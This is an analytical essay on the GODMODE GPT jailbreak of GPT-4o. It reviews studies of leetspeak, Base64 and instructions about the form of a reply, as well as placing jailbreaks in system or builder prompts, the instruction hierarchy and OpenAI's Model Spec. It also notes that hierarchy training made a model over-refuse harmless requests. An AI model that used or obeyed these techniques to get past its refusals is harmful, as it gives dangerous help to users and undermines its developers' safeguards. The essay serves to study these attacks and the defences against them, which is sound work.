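A filter that blocked strange spelling would block messages from many people who have dyslexia, are writing in a second language or are typing on a phone in a hurry. It would also miss every correctly spelled jailbreak. A safeguard has to recover the words and then judge what the message means. Odd spelling might justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence of bad intent because it is so common in innocent messages.

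Now suppose a reader asks the same chatbot, in correctly spelled English, who the murderer is in a detective novel, and wants the answer in leetspeak. The library has trained its chatbot never to reveal endings. Its safety examples cover this kind of request, and an input filter can read every word. The chatbot should refuse, just as it would if the reader hadn't mentioned leetspeak. Asking for leetspeak isn't suspicious in itself, since another reader might want a birthday greeting in the same style.

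If the chatbot nevertheless replies "th3 butl3r", a filter looking for "the butler" in its replies will miss it. Mismatched generalisation, where a question is too unusual for the safety training, can't explain why the chatbot answered, because the question was ordinary. Either the chatbot's refusal was unreliable to begin with, or the instruction about style weakened it. Asking the same question many times without the leetspeak instruction would help show which. Giving the filter the same answer in both spellings would test it separately.

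## What experiments show about leetspeak, alone and combined

Nobody compared GODMODE GPT with and without its leetspeak, but researchers have measured how often leetspeak and other disguises get past a model's refusals, first on earlier models and later on GPT-4o and its successors. Their results make it unlikely that leetspeak alone broke GPT-4o, although it may have helped in combination with other techniques in the prompt.

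### GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested leetspeak on its own against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They assembled 32 requests that the models should refuse. Half were the harmful examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the other half came, with some rewording, from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Developers had used examples like these in safety training, so they were a hard test for a jailbreak. The researchers sent each request to both models in about 30 ways, including unaltered as a control. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

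They labelled the replies by hand because many were in code or contained encoding errors. A reply counted as a success if it was on topic, whatever its quality, and as "unclear" if it was neither on topic nor a refusal. The table converts some of their published rates for GPT-4 into counts out of 32.

| What GPT-4 received | Answered on topic | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 (3%) | 30 | 1 |
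| Leetspeak | 3 (9%) | 27 | 2 |
| ROT13 | 5 (16%) | 7 | 20 |
| Base64, request only | 3 (9%) | 28 | 1 |
| Base64, answer only | 2 (6%) | 30 | 0 |
| Base64, request and answer | 11 (34%) | 21 | 0 |
| Strongest combination of methods | 30 (94%) | 1 | 1 |

With leetspeak, the success rate rose from 3 to 9 per cent, but that is a rise from one reply in 32 to three, which could easily be due to chance. If four successes were divided at random between two batches of 32, the split would be at least as uneven as three to one about 61 per cent of the time. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.61, whereas researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

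Both batches contained the same 32 requests, so a test for matched pairs suits the design better than this calculation, which treats the batches as independent samples. That test gives a p-value of 0.5 if the request that succeeded in plain English also succeeded in leetspeak, and about 0.63 if it did not.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from leetspeak either. Leetspeak's three successes in 32 are compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 25 per cent. The control succeeded once, so a method needed at least eight successes to differ significantly from it at the 0.05 level in Fisher's test. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only large effects. On Claude v1.3, neither leetspeak nor the plain request succeeded.

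GPT-4 answered three of the leetspeak requests, refused 27 and gave an unclear reply to two, so it could evidently read most of them and recognised that it should refuse. With ROT13, by contrast, it gave 20 unclear replies. The usual explanation of a leetspeak jailbreak is that the model can read the text but its safety training does not carry over to the new spelling. For GPT-4, the first part held, but the second mostly did not.

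### Competing objectives

In the Base64 tests, encoding the answer as well as the request made a large difference. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the increase over encoding only the request, and about 0.003 for the increase over the plain request. Mismatched generalisation explains why an encoded request might get through, but not why the form of the answer would matter. Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives to explain that.

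A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use. A jailbreak can make them conflict by adding an instruction that looks harmless, such as one about the reply's opening, wording or style, but is hard to follow while refusing in the usual way. If the model follows the instruction, it begins its reply in a way that seldom led to a refusal in its training text, so it is more likely to continue with the answer than to stop and refuse.

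Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot who the murderer is and wants the reply in rhyme. The chatbot learned to refuse from examples in prose, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal endings." If it begins a verse about a country house and its guests, the most likely next lines may name the murderer. It could refuse in rhyme, just as it could refuse in leetspeak, so the instructions don't strictly contradict each other. But its training examples probably included few rhyming refusals, so it is less likely to produce one.

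Wei and colleagues checked this explanation by changing one element of a jailbreak at a time. An instruction to begin the reply with a fixed opening succeeded on 22 per cent of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6 per cent when they replaced that opening with a plain greeting. A set of rules about wording succeeded on 25 per cent, and on none when they reversed the rules. The second comparison is much stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.005 by Fisher's test, against about 0.15 for the first.

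A demand for leetspeak answers could work in the same way. Wei and colleagues tested Base64 questions and Base64 answers separately, but their list of methods contains only one leetspeak entry, so they did not make the same comparison for leetspeak. That comparison would have helped most, because both of Pliny's jailbreaks involved leetspeak answers.

The researchers' strongest method combined Base64 with several instructions about the form of the reply, but did not include leetspeak. It succeeded on 94 per cent of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and on 93 per cent of a second set of 317, which they had not looked at while designing the method. A public role-play prompt that also combined several techniques succeeded 75 per cent of the time on GPT-4 but failed every time on Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play.

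Leetspeak was only one of the launch-day prompt's instructions, so the prompt is more like these combinations than the test of leetspeak alone. The other instructions could have been mostly responsible for the jailbreak.

### Tests on GPT-4o and later models

Huang (2024) found that single text transformations did poorly, but that making 25 varied attempts at each request succeeded for 88.1 per cent of requests to GPT-4o.

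Repeated attempts can greatly raise a success rate even if the method doesn't improve. If a jailbreak works 9 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, 25 attempts have a 91 per cent chance of at least one success. At 3 per cent per attempt, the chance is still 53 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse one request nearly every time and another only half the time, so the true figures would usually be lower.

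Even so, repeated attempts can have a large effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 replies to each of a set of requests without changing the wording. For half of the requests, a fairly strict judge counted at least one reply as a success, even though no jailbreak was used. A fair test of a jailbreak therefore has to give the plain request as many attempts as the jailbreak gets. This applies to Pliny's results too, since he said a few retries usually got a failing prompt to work again.

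In August and September 2025, Schwarz put leetspeak versions of sensitive phrases into the comments of a harmless program and asked GPT-4o and two other models to analyse it. Each model recognised the phrases in all 100 trials, and none produced a plan or code for acting on them. Schwarz acknowledged that asking only for an analysis had probably reduced the harmful outputs. None of the models refused, so the experiment is better evidence that GPT-4o could read leetspeak than that leetspeak failed to get past its refusals.

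Another of his experiments shows how much the framing can matter. He wrote a poem describing a routine for deleting files and asked the same three models for the "intended script". All three wrote something structured like such a script in every trial. They had decoded the hidden meaning in both experiments, but he asked them to do something with it only in the second.

The highest recent success rate for obfuscated text comes from *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). They tested five families of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each, on seven small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Obfuscation succeeded most often, with a pooled rate of 62.3 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for direct requests. Its rate ranged from 56 to 72 per cent across the models, so the result was not due to a single weak model.

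A large majority of the successes in that headline rate were partial. A language model labelled each response harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused, and the first two counted as successes. Only 7.1 per cent of the obfuscation responses, or 25 of 350, were fully harmful. Obfuscation still had the highest rate by this stricter measure, because the other four families together produced only 20 fully harmful responses in 1,400.

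The judge may also be unreliable. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. They chose the rule for counting successes after seeing the judge's results. The judge was one of the seven models under test, so it marked its own answers. Their obfuscation family pools leetspeak with Base64, ROT13, Pig Latin, spaced-out letters and other languages, so the 62.3 per cent can't be read as a rate for leetspeak alone.

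Other recent tests rank obfuscation lower. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 9.4 per cent of the conversations that used them, the lowest rate among seven families of techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the highest average rates for role-play and templates, and for prompts that wrap a request in a structured format. It also found that jailbreaks lowered the rate of unsafe responses to requests for sexual content, from 20.3 per cent to 17.7 per cent.

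Fixed prompts of any kind have become less effective against the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared static templates with methods that adapt to the model's replies. Of the four families of attack, static templates did worst on both models tested against all four. The best adaptive method succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent on Fable 5. These rates are for whole families, but leetspeak alone is a fixed transformation, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

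In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, including leetspeak, to 25 harmful biology requests and ran the exchanges through the classifier that protects Anthropic's stronger models. A few methods, including some complex ciphers, often got past it. The rest had success rates near zero, and leetspeak was probably among them, because the researchers used it as their example of an easy cipher. OpenAI did not have this filter in 2024, so the result is better evidence of how leetspeak performs now than of how it performed then.

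Their collection also contains a prompt they call "Pliny Godmode". They cite an X post whose ID number dates it to 29 June 2024, a month after GODMODE GPT, so the prompt may not be the text that Pliny built into the custom GPT. Zhu and colleagues classed it as a mixture of prompt injection, a persona and disguised output, and put it among the jailbreaks that don't rely on a cipher. So at least one prompt that Pliny published under that name mainly used techniques other than respelling.

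This evidence suggests that leetspeak was not the main cause. GPT-4 refused most leetspeak requests a year before GPT-4o appeared, and OpenAI knew about the technique by then. GPT-4o could have been more vulnerable than its predecessor, but no published test shows that it was. More likely, Pliny's other instructions weakened the refusals, and the leetspeak answers either helped a little or were there for style.

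### What counts as a success

All of these rates depend on the method used to judge the replies. The simplest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count it as a success if none appears. It also counts nonsense, evasions and answers to a different question as successes.

Keyword matching can greatly overstate how often a jailbreak works. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data and scored the replies of three open-weight models in two ways. The average success rate was 96.0 per cent by keyword matching and 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether the replies were useful. Niloy and Rahaman found that their own keyword list contained only straight apostrophes, so it had missed refusals that used curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 replies scored as successes with that list were refusals.

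In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) aimed to replace such counts with a measure of how much a reply would help the person asking. They had noticed that an earlier paper reported a success against GPT-4, using a request in Scots Gaelic, based on a reply it had cut short. When they generated full replies to the same request, none contained usable information.

Their benchmark has 313 requests and a language model as judge. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark calculates:

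score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and every refusal scores zero. Suppose the library's chatbot, asked for the murderer, replies, "It was one of the guests." A keyword search would count this as a full success because the chatbot didn't refuse. A judge might rate the reply 2 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is, which convert to 0.25 and 0.5 and average to a score of 0.375. "It was the butler, who had forged the will" might get top marks for both and score 1.

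The second reply would also score 1 if the murderer was really the cook and the judge had not read the book. A judge without specialist knowledge may not notice that a convincing answer is wrong. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions with answers that people could check, but a more convincing answer still scores higher, and the formula doesn't compare it with a known solution.

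They compared their judge with five people who rated 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than the people did, while their judge scored them 0.01 higher. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that other judging methods tend to overestimate success.

Unlike the other methods in Souly and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation classifier scored replies too low, by 0.16. For replies that people considered at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76. A calm, practical answer to a dangerous question may contain little that the classifier would flag. If ChatGPT used a similar classifier in May 2024, it could have missed some jailbroken answers, even those written in standard spelling.

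Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o. Only two had average scores above 0.5, and both used a second language model to rewrite the request. Choosing the best of the 37 for each request raised the average to 0.95. Most of the jailbreaks were therefore weak individually, but someone who tried all of them could get a good answer to almost any request in the benchmark.

Futurism's two tests of GODMODE GPT would count as successful jailbreaks by Wei and colleagues' criteria, but scoring them with StrongREJECT would also require the full replies and a judgement of how helpful they would have been.

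### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak that makes a model more willing to answer can also make its answers worse. A long or strange prompt gives the model more to keep track of, and encoding a question may lose some of its meaning. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to measure ability separately from willingness. They applied jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. They also applied the same jailbreaks to ordinary multiple-choice questions and gave those to GPT-4o. Refusals were not an issue in either experiment, so lower scores reflected worse answers. The jailbreaks that most often overcame refusals in other tests also tended to lower scores the most.

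Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy directly. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to overcome those refusals, and checked the answers against the known solutions. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

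If a model normally gets 80 per cent of questions right and a jailbreak cuts this to 40 per cent, the tax is 50 per cent. The calculation leaves out refusals, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent across the eight methods tested. It could differ widely even between methods that were equally good at preventing refusals, so success rates alone are a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

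None of those eight methods was leetspeak, but Zhu and colleagues later measured its effect on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Across all 28 jailbreaks tested, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7 per cent when it could reason at length before answering. Leetspeak was among the disguises that barely reduced the more capable models' accuracy. Difficult ciphers still caused large losses, and accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall.

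Leetspeak rarely overcomes a refusal by itself, but when something else does, using leetspeak probably doesn't make the answer much worse. This is a reason not to dismiss the GODMODE GPT screenshots as gibberish that only looked dangerous. However, GPT-4o was an earlier model from another company, and how much leetspeak worsens its answers is unknown. Even a small effect could matter for a chemical procedure, where one wrong quantity or missing step can ruin the result or injure the person following it.

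### The objection that the answers were already online

BGR's writer thought people could find GODMODE GPT's answers without a chatbot. If so, the jailbreak embarrassed OpenAI but gave its users little they couldn't have found elsewhere.

Research practice gives this objection some support. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing replies would add little danger. In 2024, they knew of no real-world harm from jailbreaks beyond minor damage to technology companies' reputations. OpenAI's risk ratings for GPT-4o, none above medium, also fit the objection.

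They respond to the objection by distinguishing an answer from a jailbreak. A published answer gives readers one piece of information, which they may be able to find by searching, while a jailbreak lets people ask any question, including ones that nobody has answered in public. The danger of GODMODE GPT therefore can't be judged from the availability of the recipes in Pliny's screenshots. It depends on the hardest useful question that the GPT would have answered correctly, and nobody established what that was.

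A chatbot can also do things that a search engine can't, such as explain a step the user didn't understand, adapt instructions to the materials at hand, or combine information from several sources. For fraud and harassment, the user often needs help with writing rather than information. A web search won't write 50 convincing messages to 50 different people.

These are reasons to expect some additional risk, but they don't measure it. To measure it, researchers could give one group a jailbroken model and another a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have served as well. It probably would have for the recipes in the screenshots. A search is less likely to match tailored help, and will become even less likely to as models learn to solve problems whose solutions aren't online, especially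 if jailbreaks reduce their abilities less and less, as Zhu and colleagues expect.

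## Why a custom GPT's instructions carry more weight than a user's message

Pliny put the launch-day prompt in a user message to GPT-4o, but put GODMODE GPT's jailbreak in the builder instructions, which the model received before any user message. Even if the wording was the same, the model may have given it more weight in the custom GPT.

### Where builder instructions sit

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, divided into messages. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes four types of message. The system message, which only the application's developer can write, contains general instructions, safety guidelines and a list of available tools. User messages contain what the person types, model outputs are the chatbot's replies, and tool outputs contain material such as search results. Special tokens mark each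 message's type for the model.

A custom GPT's builder is in roughly the same position as that developer, since the builder's text also comes before the user's messages and applies to every conversation. But ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application, so OpenAI can put its own text ahead of the builder's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it arranged the two in May 2024. The builder's instructions may have followed OpenAI's text within one system message, or formed a separate message after it.

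Suppose the library lets each branch set up its own version of the chatbot. One branch writes, "Recommend one crime novel at a time, and ask what the reader thought of the last one." A reader opens this version and types, "Any set on trains?" The model receives the branch's instructions, labeled as coming from whoever set up the chatbot, followed by the reader's question. If a reader pastes the same instructions into the ordinary chatbot, the model receives them labeled as coming from the reader.

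A label affects a model's behaviour only if training has taught the model to respond to it. Wallace and colleagues argued that the models of the time often gave a system prompt no more priority than a user's message, which is why users could easily talk a chatbot out of its instructions. They were describing conflicts, in which the system prompt forbids something and the user asks for it anyway, so builder instructions could still carry more weight where there was no conflict. In GODMODE GPT the builder and the user wanted the same thing, and a system prompt that is poor at restraining a determined user can still set a tone that the user is happy to go along with.

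### The same text in both positions

The closest available comparison is a single test in Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments. They took a role-play text telling the model to adopt an unethical persona from a public jailbreak-sharing site, and tried it with their 32 requests both as a user's message and as the system prompt. The table converts their published rates into counts.

| Model | Answered with the persona text in the user's message | Answered with the persona text in the system prompt |
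|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 32 (0%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21 of 32 (66%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

GPT-4 refused every request in the first case and answered more than half in the second. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below one in a million, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.07, partly because the text already worked so often in a user's message that it had less room to improve.

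When Wei and colleagues moved the persona text into the system prompt, it replaced the line they used there in their other tests of the GPT models, OpenAI's suggested "You are a helpful assistant." The comparison therefore shows what someone gains from controlling the whole system prompt, but a custom GPT's builder may control only part of it.

The persona text may also exaggerate the effect. Wei and colleagues chose it because it had the site's highest effectiveness score, and OpenAI could easily have seen such a well-known text and trained GPT-4 to refuse it. If the training examples had the text in user messages, as ordinary ChatGPT users would have sent it, GPT-4 may not have learned to refuse it in a system prompt. This would be mismatched generalisation caused by an unusual position rather than unusual spelling.

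Good wording can evidently matter more than position, since the most successful public role-play prompt in the same study worked better against GPT-4 in a user's message than the persona text did in the system prompt. The launch-day prompt already worked when users pasted it in, so if Pliny reused it for GODMODE GPT, moving it into the custom GPT's instructions may have made it only slightly more effective.

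There are other reasons for caution in applying the result to GODMODE GPT. Wei and colleagues tested a single text on 32 requests in April and May 2023, a year before GPT-4o came out. They used the API rather than a custom GPT. GPT-4 also resisted the text better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in both positions, and GPT-4o may have resisted it better still. The experiment makes it plausible that builder instructions gave Pliny an advantage, but it can't show how large that advantage was.

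Wei and colleagues noted that this test fell outside their definition of a jailbreak attack, which assumed that an attacker using a chat interface could not change the system prompt. They took the idea for the test from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, so OpenAI had described the weakness publicly by spring 2023. After OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, the assumption about the system prompt no longer held for anyone willing to build and share one.

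### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o came out. Their main concern was prompt injection. In one of their examples, an email assistant opens a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant follows it. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different privileges, and Wallace and colleagues proposed doing the same for instructions.

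"The Instruction Hierarchy" ranks the system message highest, followed by user messages, model outputs and tool outputs. A lower-ranking instruction can be aligned or misaligned with those above it. If a developer sets up a car salesman chatbot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned and the chatbot should comply. If the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar, the request is misaligned, and the chatbot should ignore it or, if it can't, refuse.

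"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how OpenAI trained a model on lower-ranking instructions that were either aligned or misaligned with higher-ranking ones. For aligned instructions, OpenAI split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into a poem, a language and a length. It put these pieces at different levels and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, OpenAI trained the model to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranking text. Instructions in web pages and other tool outputs always counted as misaligned.

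Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. They reported that resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 per cent, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. They had left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether the training would also help against them, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 per cent. Explaining the ranking in the system message of a model that had not been trained on the examples worked much less well.

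The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. It did worse than the comparison version on two tests of harmless messages that resembled attacks, such as permitted questions wrapped in jailbreak text. On most other tests, it followed legitimate instructions almost as well as before.

GPT-4o did not have this training when Pliny jailbroke it. According to Willison, the first OpenAI model to use the instruction hierarchy was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024. He also reported that Pliny had got past a system prompt telling GPT-4o mini to translate English into French, using a message that asked for a haiku in English. The training was meant to settle such conflicts in the developer's favour, and Willison commented, "Clearly not quite there yet!"

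### Whether it would have stopped GODMODE GPT

The ranking protects an honest builder from a hostile user. If a library branch writes "Never reveal an ending" and a reader tells the chatbot to ignore that rule, the chatbot follows the branch's instruction.

Suppose somebody at the branch writes "Always reveal the murderer" in the system message, against the library's policy, and a reader asks who did it. The reader's question is aligned with the instruction above it, so under the hierarchy the chatbot should answer. The library's policy is in the chatbot's safety training, not in any message, and the 2024 ranking had no level above the system message where the library could have put it. GODMODE GPT had the same structure, with OpenAI in the library's place. Wallace and colleagues observed that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, because they target behaviour a model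 learned in training.

Applying the ranking strictly could even have made things worse, because it leads a model to give more weight to the instructions that a hostile builder controls.

In an appendix, however, Wallace and colleagues state that they put the jailbreaks in the system message in their tests and paired them with unsafe requests. This is close to what Pliny did with GODMODE GPT, yet the trained model still refused considerably more often than the comparison version. The ranking can't explain that result, because no message in those tests outranked the jailbreak.

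The training may have made the model more suspicious of manipulative wording wherever it appeared. The rise in refusals of harmless questions wrapped in jailbreak text fits this explanation. Alternatively, the appendix may describe the set-up wrongly, since the paper's illustration of a jailbreak puts it in the user's message. Either way, the result is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a GPT-4 judge counted only whether the model refused.

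If GPT-4o had received the same training, GODMODE GPT might have failed more often. But that would have been a side effect of the training, and Pliny could have kept rewording his instructions until they worked, as he did with his other prompts. Dealing directly with a hostile builder requires something with higher priority than the builder's instructions.

### Rules above the builder

OpenAI had already put that principle in its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. It published the first version in May 2024, the month of both jailbreaks. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the spec's "chain of command" as platform (OpenAI itself), then developer, then user, then tool.

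The Model Spec also contained rules that no developer or user could set aside. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* explained that "subject to its rules" the Spec left all remaining power to developers, for applications built on the API, and to end users. A custom GPT's builder doesn't quite fit either description, but the rules would have applied in both roles. An instruction to answer everything is therefore invalid wherever it conflicts with a rule, even if the builder and the user both want the answer.

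The rules still left much to judgement. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse a request for shoplifting tips but answer a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. Someone could pretend to own a shop. OpenAI called such deception human misuse rather than a fault in the model, and said it might act against the user's account.

The Model Spec therefore had rules for dealing with a hostile builder, but a model follows such rules only as far as its training has taught it to. If GPT-4o had followed them reliably, GODMODE GPT would have refused Futurism's request for help making LSD.

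The May 2024 rules stood outside the chain of command. The next version moved them inside it, as Zvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and the order became platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. He pointed out that whoever controls the platform level can therefore change the other rules. Builders gain no new power from this because they rank below the platform.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction now has an authority level. When a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should prioritize a hard safety boundary over the request. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applies the same principle to developers. The model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe.

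The top level is now called "root". In a more recent revision, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, root-level instructions can come only from the Model Spec. A builder can't create or cancel them, even by claiming that authority in the builder instructions. The revision also lists harmful instructions from users or developers among its main sources of risk.

For GODMODE GPT, both the May 2024 version and the current one require refusal. The current version is more explicit about why, because it ranks the rules and the builder on a single scale and names developers as a possible source of harm.

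OpenAI has made a similar change to the messages its models receive. In the 2024 paper, the developer wrote the system message and nothing ranked above it. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes separate system, developer and user messages, and training that teaches models to prioritize them in that order. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* gives the full ranking as system, developer, user and tool. The developer's message now ranks second, so OpenAI can put a safety policy in the system message and expect it to prevail over the developer's text. "System message" therefore means something different in the 2024 paper than in OpenAI's recent documents.

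### Current results

OpenAI's recent models almost never fail its standard tests of the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports 99.99 per cent robustness on these tests, or about one failure in 10,000 attempts. It calls the tests saturated, meaning that they are now too easy to reveal further progress. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about five in 10,000 direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks in both cases.

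These tests measure whether a user can override instructions from the system or the developer. They show that an honest builder's instructions are now very hard to override, at least for GPT-Red. They do not cover cases where the builder is the attacker.

People can find weaknesses that an automated test misses. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on a set of instruction conflicts called IH-Challenge, and raised its average robustness from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks, its robustness rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so the trained model still failed about one time in eight. Guo and colleagues also warned that a model can learn to score well in such training by refusing too much.

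A test of conflicts between system and developer messages would be closer to the case of GODMODE GPT. *Instruction Hierarchy Robustness on System &lt;&gt; Developer Conflict*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, lists a score of 86 per cent on such a test for both GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Mini-R, which is probably the version that Guo and colleagues trained. If so, the training that helped so much elsewhere made no difference when a developer contradicted the system message. These second-hand figures for a small model are only weak evidence that conflicts caused by builders have received less attention.

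*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a training method that treats some violations as more serious than others. It ranks instructions in five levels, with the platform's safety policies at the top, and trains the model to prefer, by a certain margin, a reply that respects the ranking over one that violates it. In the simpler version, the margin grows with the number of levels between the conflicting instructions. If a builder is just one level below the platform, this version would treat a builder's defiance of the platform as a minor violation. The other version also accounts for the overridden instruction's rank, so it would require a larger margin when that instruction is a platform policy.

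Ordinary jailbreak tests may be a better guide to how a current model would respond to a hostile custom GPT builder, because they measure whether it refuses harmful requests at all. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect the public version, and half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to the training data. OpenAI reported high refusal rates and described Astra as its most robust frontier model yet.

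The improvement did not fully carry over to the next release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and changed which high-risk requests both would refuse. He thinks this only partly made up for the loss.

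## Sharing a jailbreak as a finished product

To use the launch-day prompt, people had to find the text, paste it into ChatGPT and perhaps change a few words when it failed. With GODMODE GPT, they only had to open a link and type a question. They didn't need to be good at writing prompts, and they never saw the instructions that weakened the model's refusals.

Suppose a reader finds a wording that gets the library's chatbot to name the murderers in novels, and pins it to the noticeboard. Other readers have to copy it out, and some will figure out how it works. If the reader instead sets up a version of the chatbot with that wording in its instructions and pins up a link, anyone can ask about any novel straight away, and most will learn nothing about the method.

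Pliny's launch-day prompt was text, so people could save it, post it elsewhere, translate it or try it on another company's chatbot. Everyone who opened GODMODE GPT, by contrast, was using the same GPT, which existed only on OpenAI's servers.

### What the author gives up

Anyone who builds a jailbreak into a custom GPT gives OpenAI the full instructions. Every GPT also has a unique identifier, so OpenAI could presumably identify every conversation with GODMODE GPT. To find people who had pasted in the launch-day prompt, it would have had to search users' messages for the text, and it could have missed reworded versions.

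A custom GPT is also tied to its builder's account, and building one required a paid account, so OpenAI probably had the builder's payment details. Those details don't prove who the builder is, since people can open several accounts or use someone else's card. Pliny had little to lose because he was already posting jailbreaks under a well-known pseudonym. A fraudster who wanted a steady supply of jailbroken answers would have more reason to avoid leaving such records.

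Sharing a jailbreak as a finished product also lets OpenAI remove it for everyone at once. OpenAI took down GODMODE GPT within hours, but it could not remove copies of the launch-day prompt on X.

In return, the author gets a product that more people can use and keeps the method out of sight. But the secrecy was weak. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to extract the instructions of 1,000 GPTs and succeeded with 920. Someone who opened GODMODE GPT could probably have extracted its instructions as text too. It is unclear whether anyone did so in the few hours it was online.

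### Four things that people share

The table compares three ways to share a jailbreak with a different threat, the add-on that attacks the person who installs it.

| Form | What the user does | Who can find it | What the provider can remove | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak posted as text | Pastes it in and perhaps edits it | Anyone who comes across a copy | Nothing outside its own service | Other people, or a user who trusts a bad answer |
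| Jailbreak GPT shared by link | Opens the link | Anyone who gets the link | The GPT, for everyone at once | The same people |
| Jailbreak GPT listed in the store | Searches and opens it | Anyone who searches the store | The GPT and its listing | The same people |
| Malicious add-on | Installs or opens it, thinking it is useful | Depends on where the attacker puts it | Its listing, but perhaps not copies that people have installed | The person who installs it |

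Strangers can find a GPT listed in the store by searching for a suitable word, while a link depends on somebody sharing it. The difference shrinks when a popular account posts the link or other websites collect links. Su and colleagues describe GPTs Hunter, an independent catalogue that by its own count listed 507,000 GPTs in March 2024. It copied OpenAI's store and also accepted links from users, so someone could submit a GPT that its builder had never listed in the store.

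Limiting who can see a GPT doesn't necessarily bring closer checks either. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, built what looked like a simple task manager on OpenAI's platform and put a list of phishing addresses in its files. They made one version public and another visible only to a workspace, and the platform's moderation stopped neither. They deleted both after the experiment. GODMODE GPT should have been easier to catch than the task manager because its name and announcement revealed its purpose.

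### Willing users

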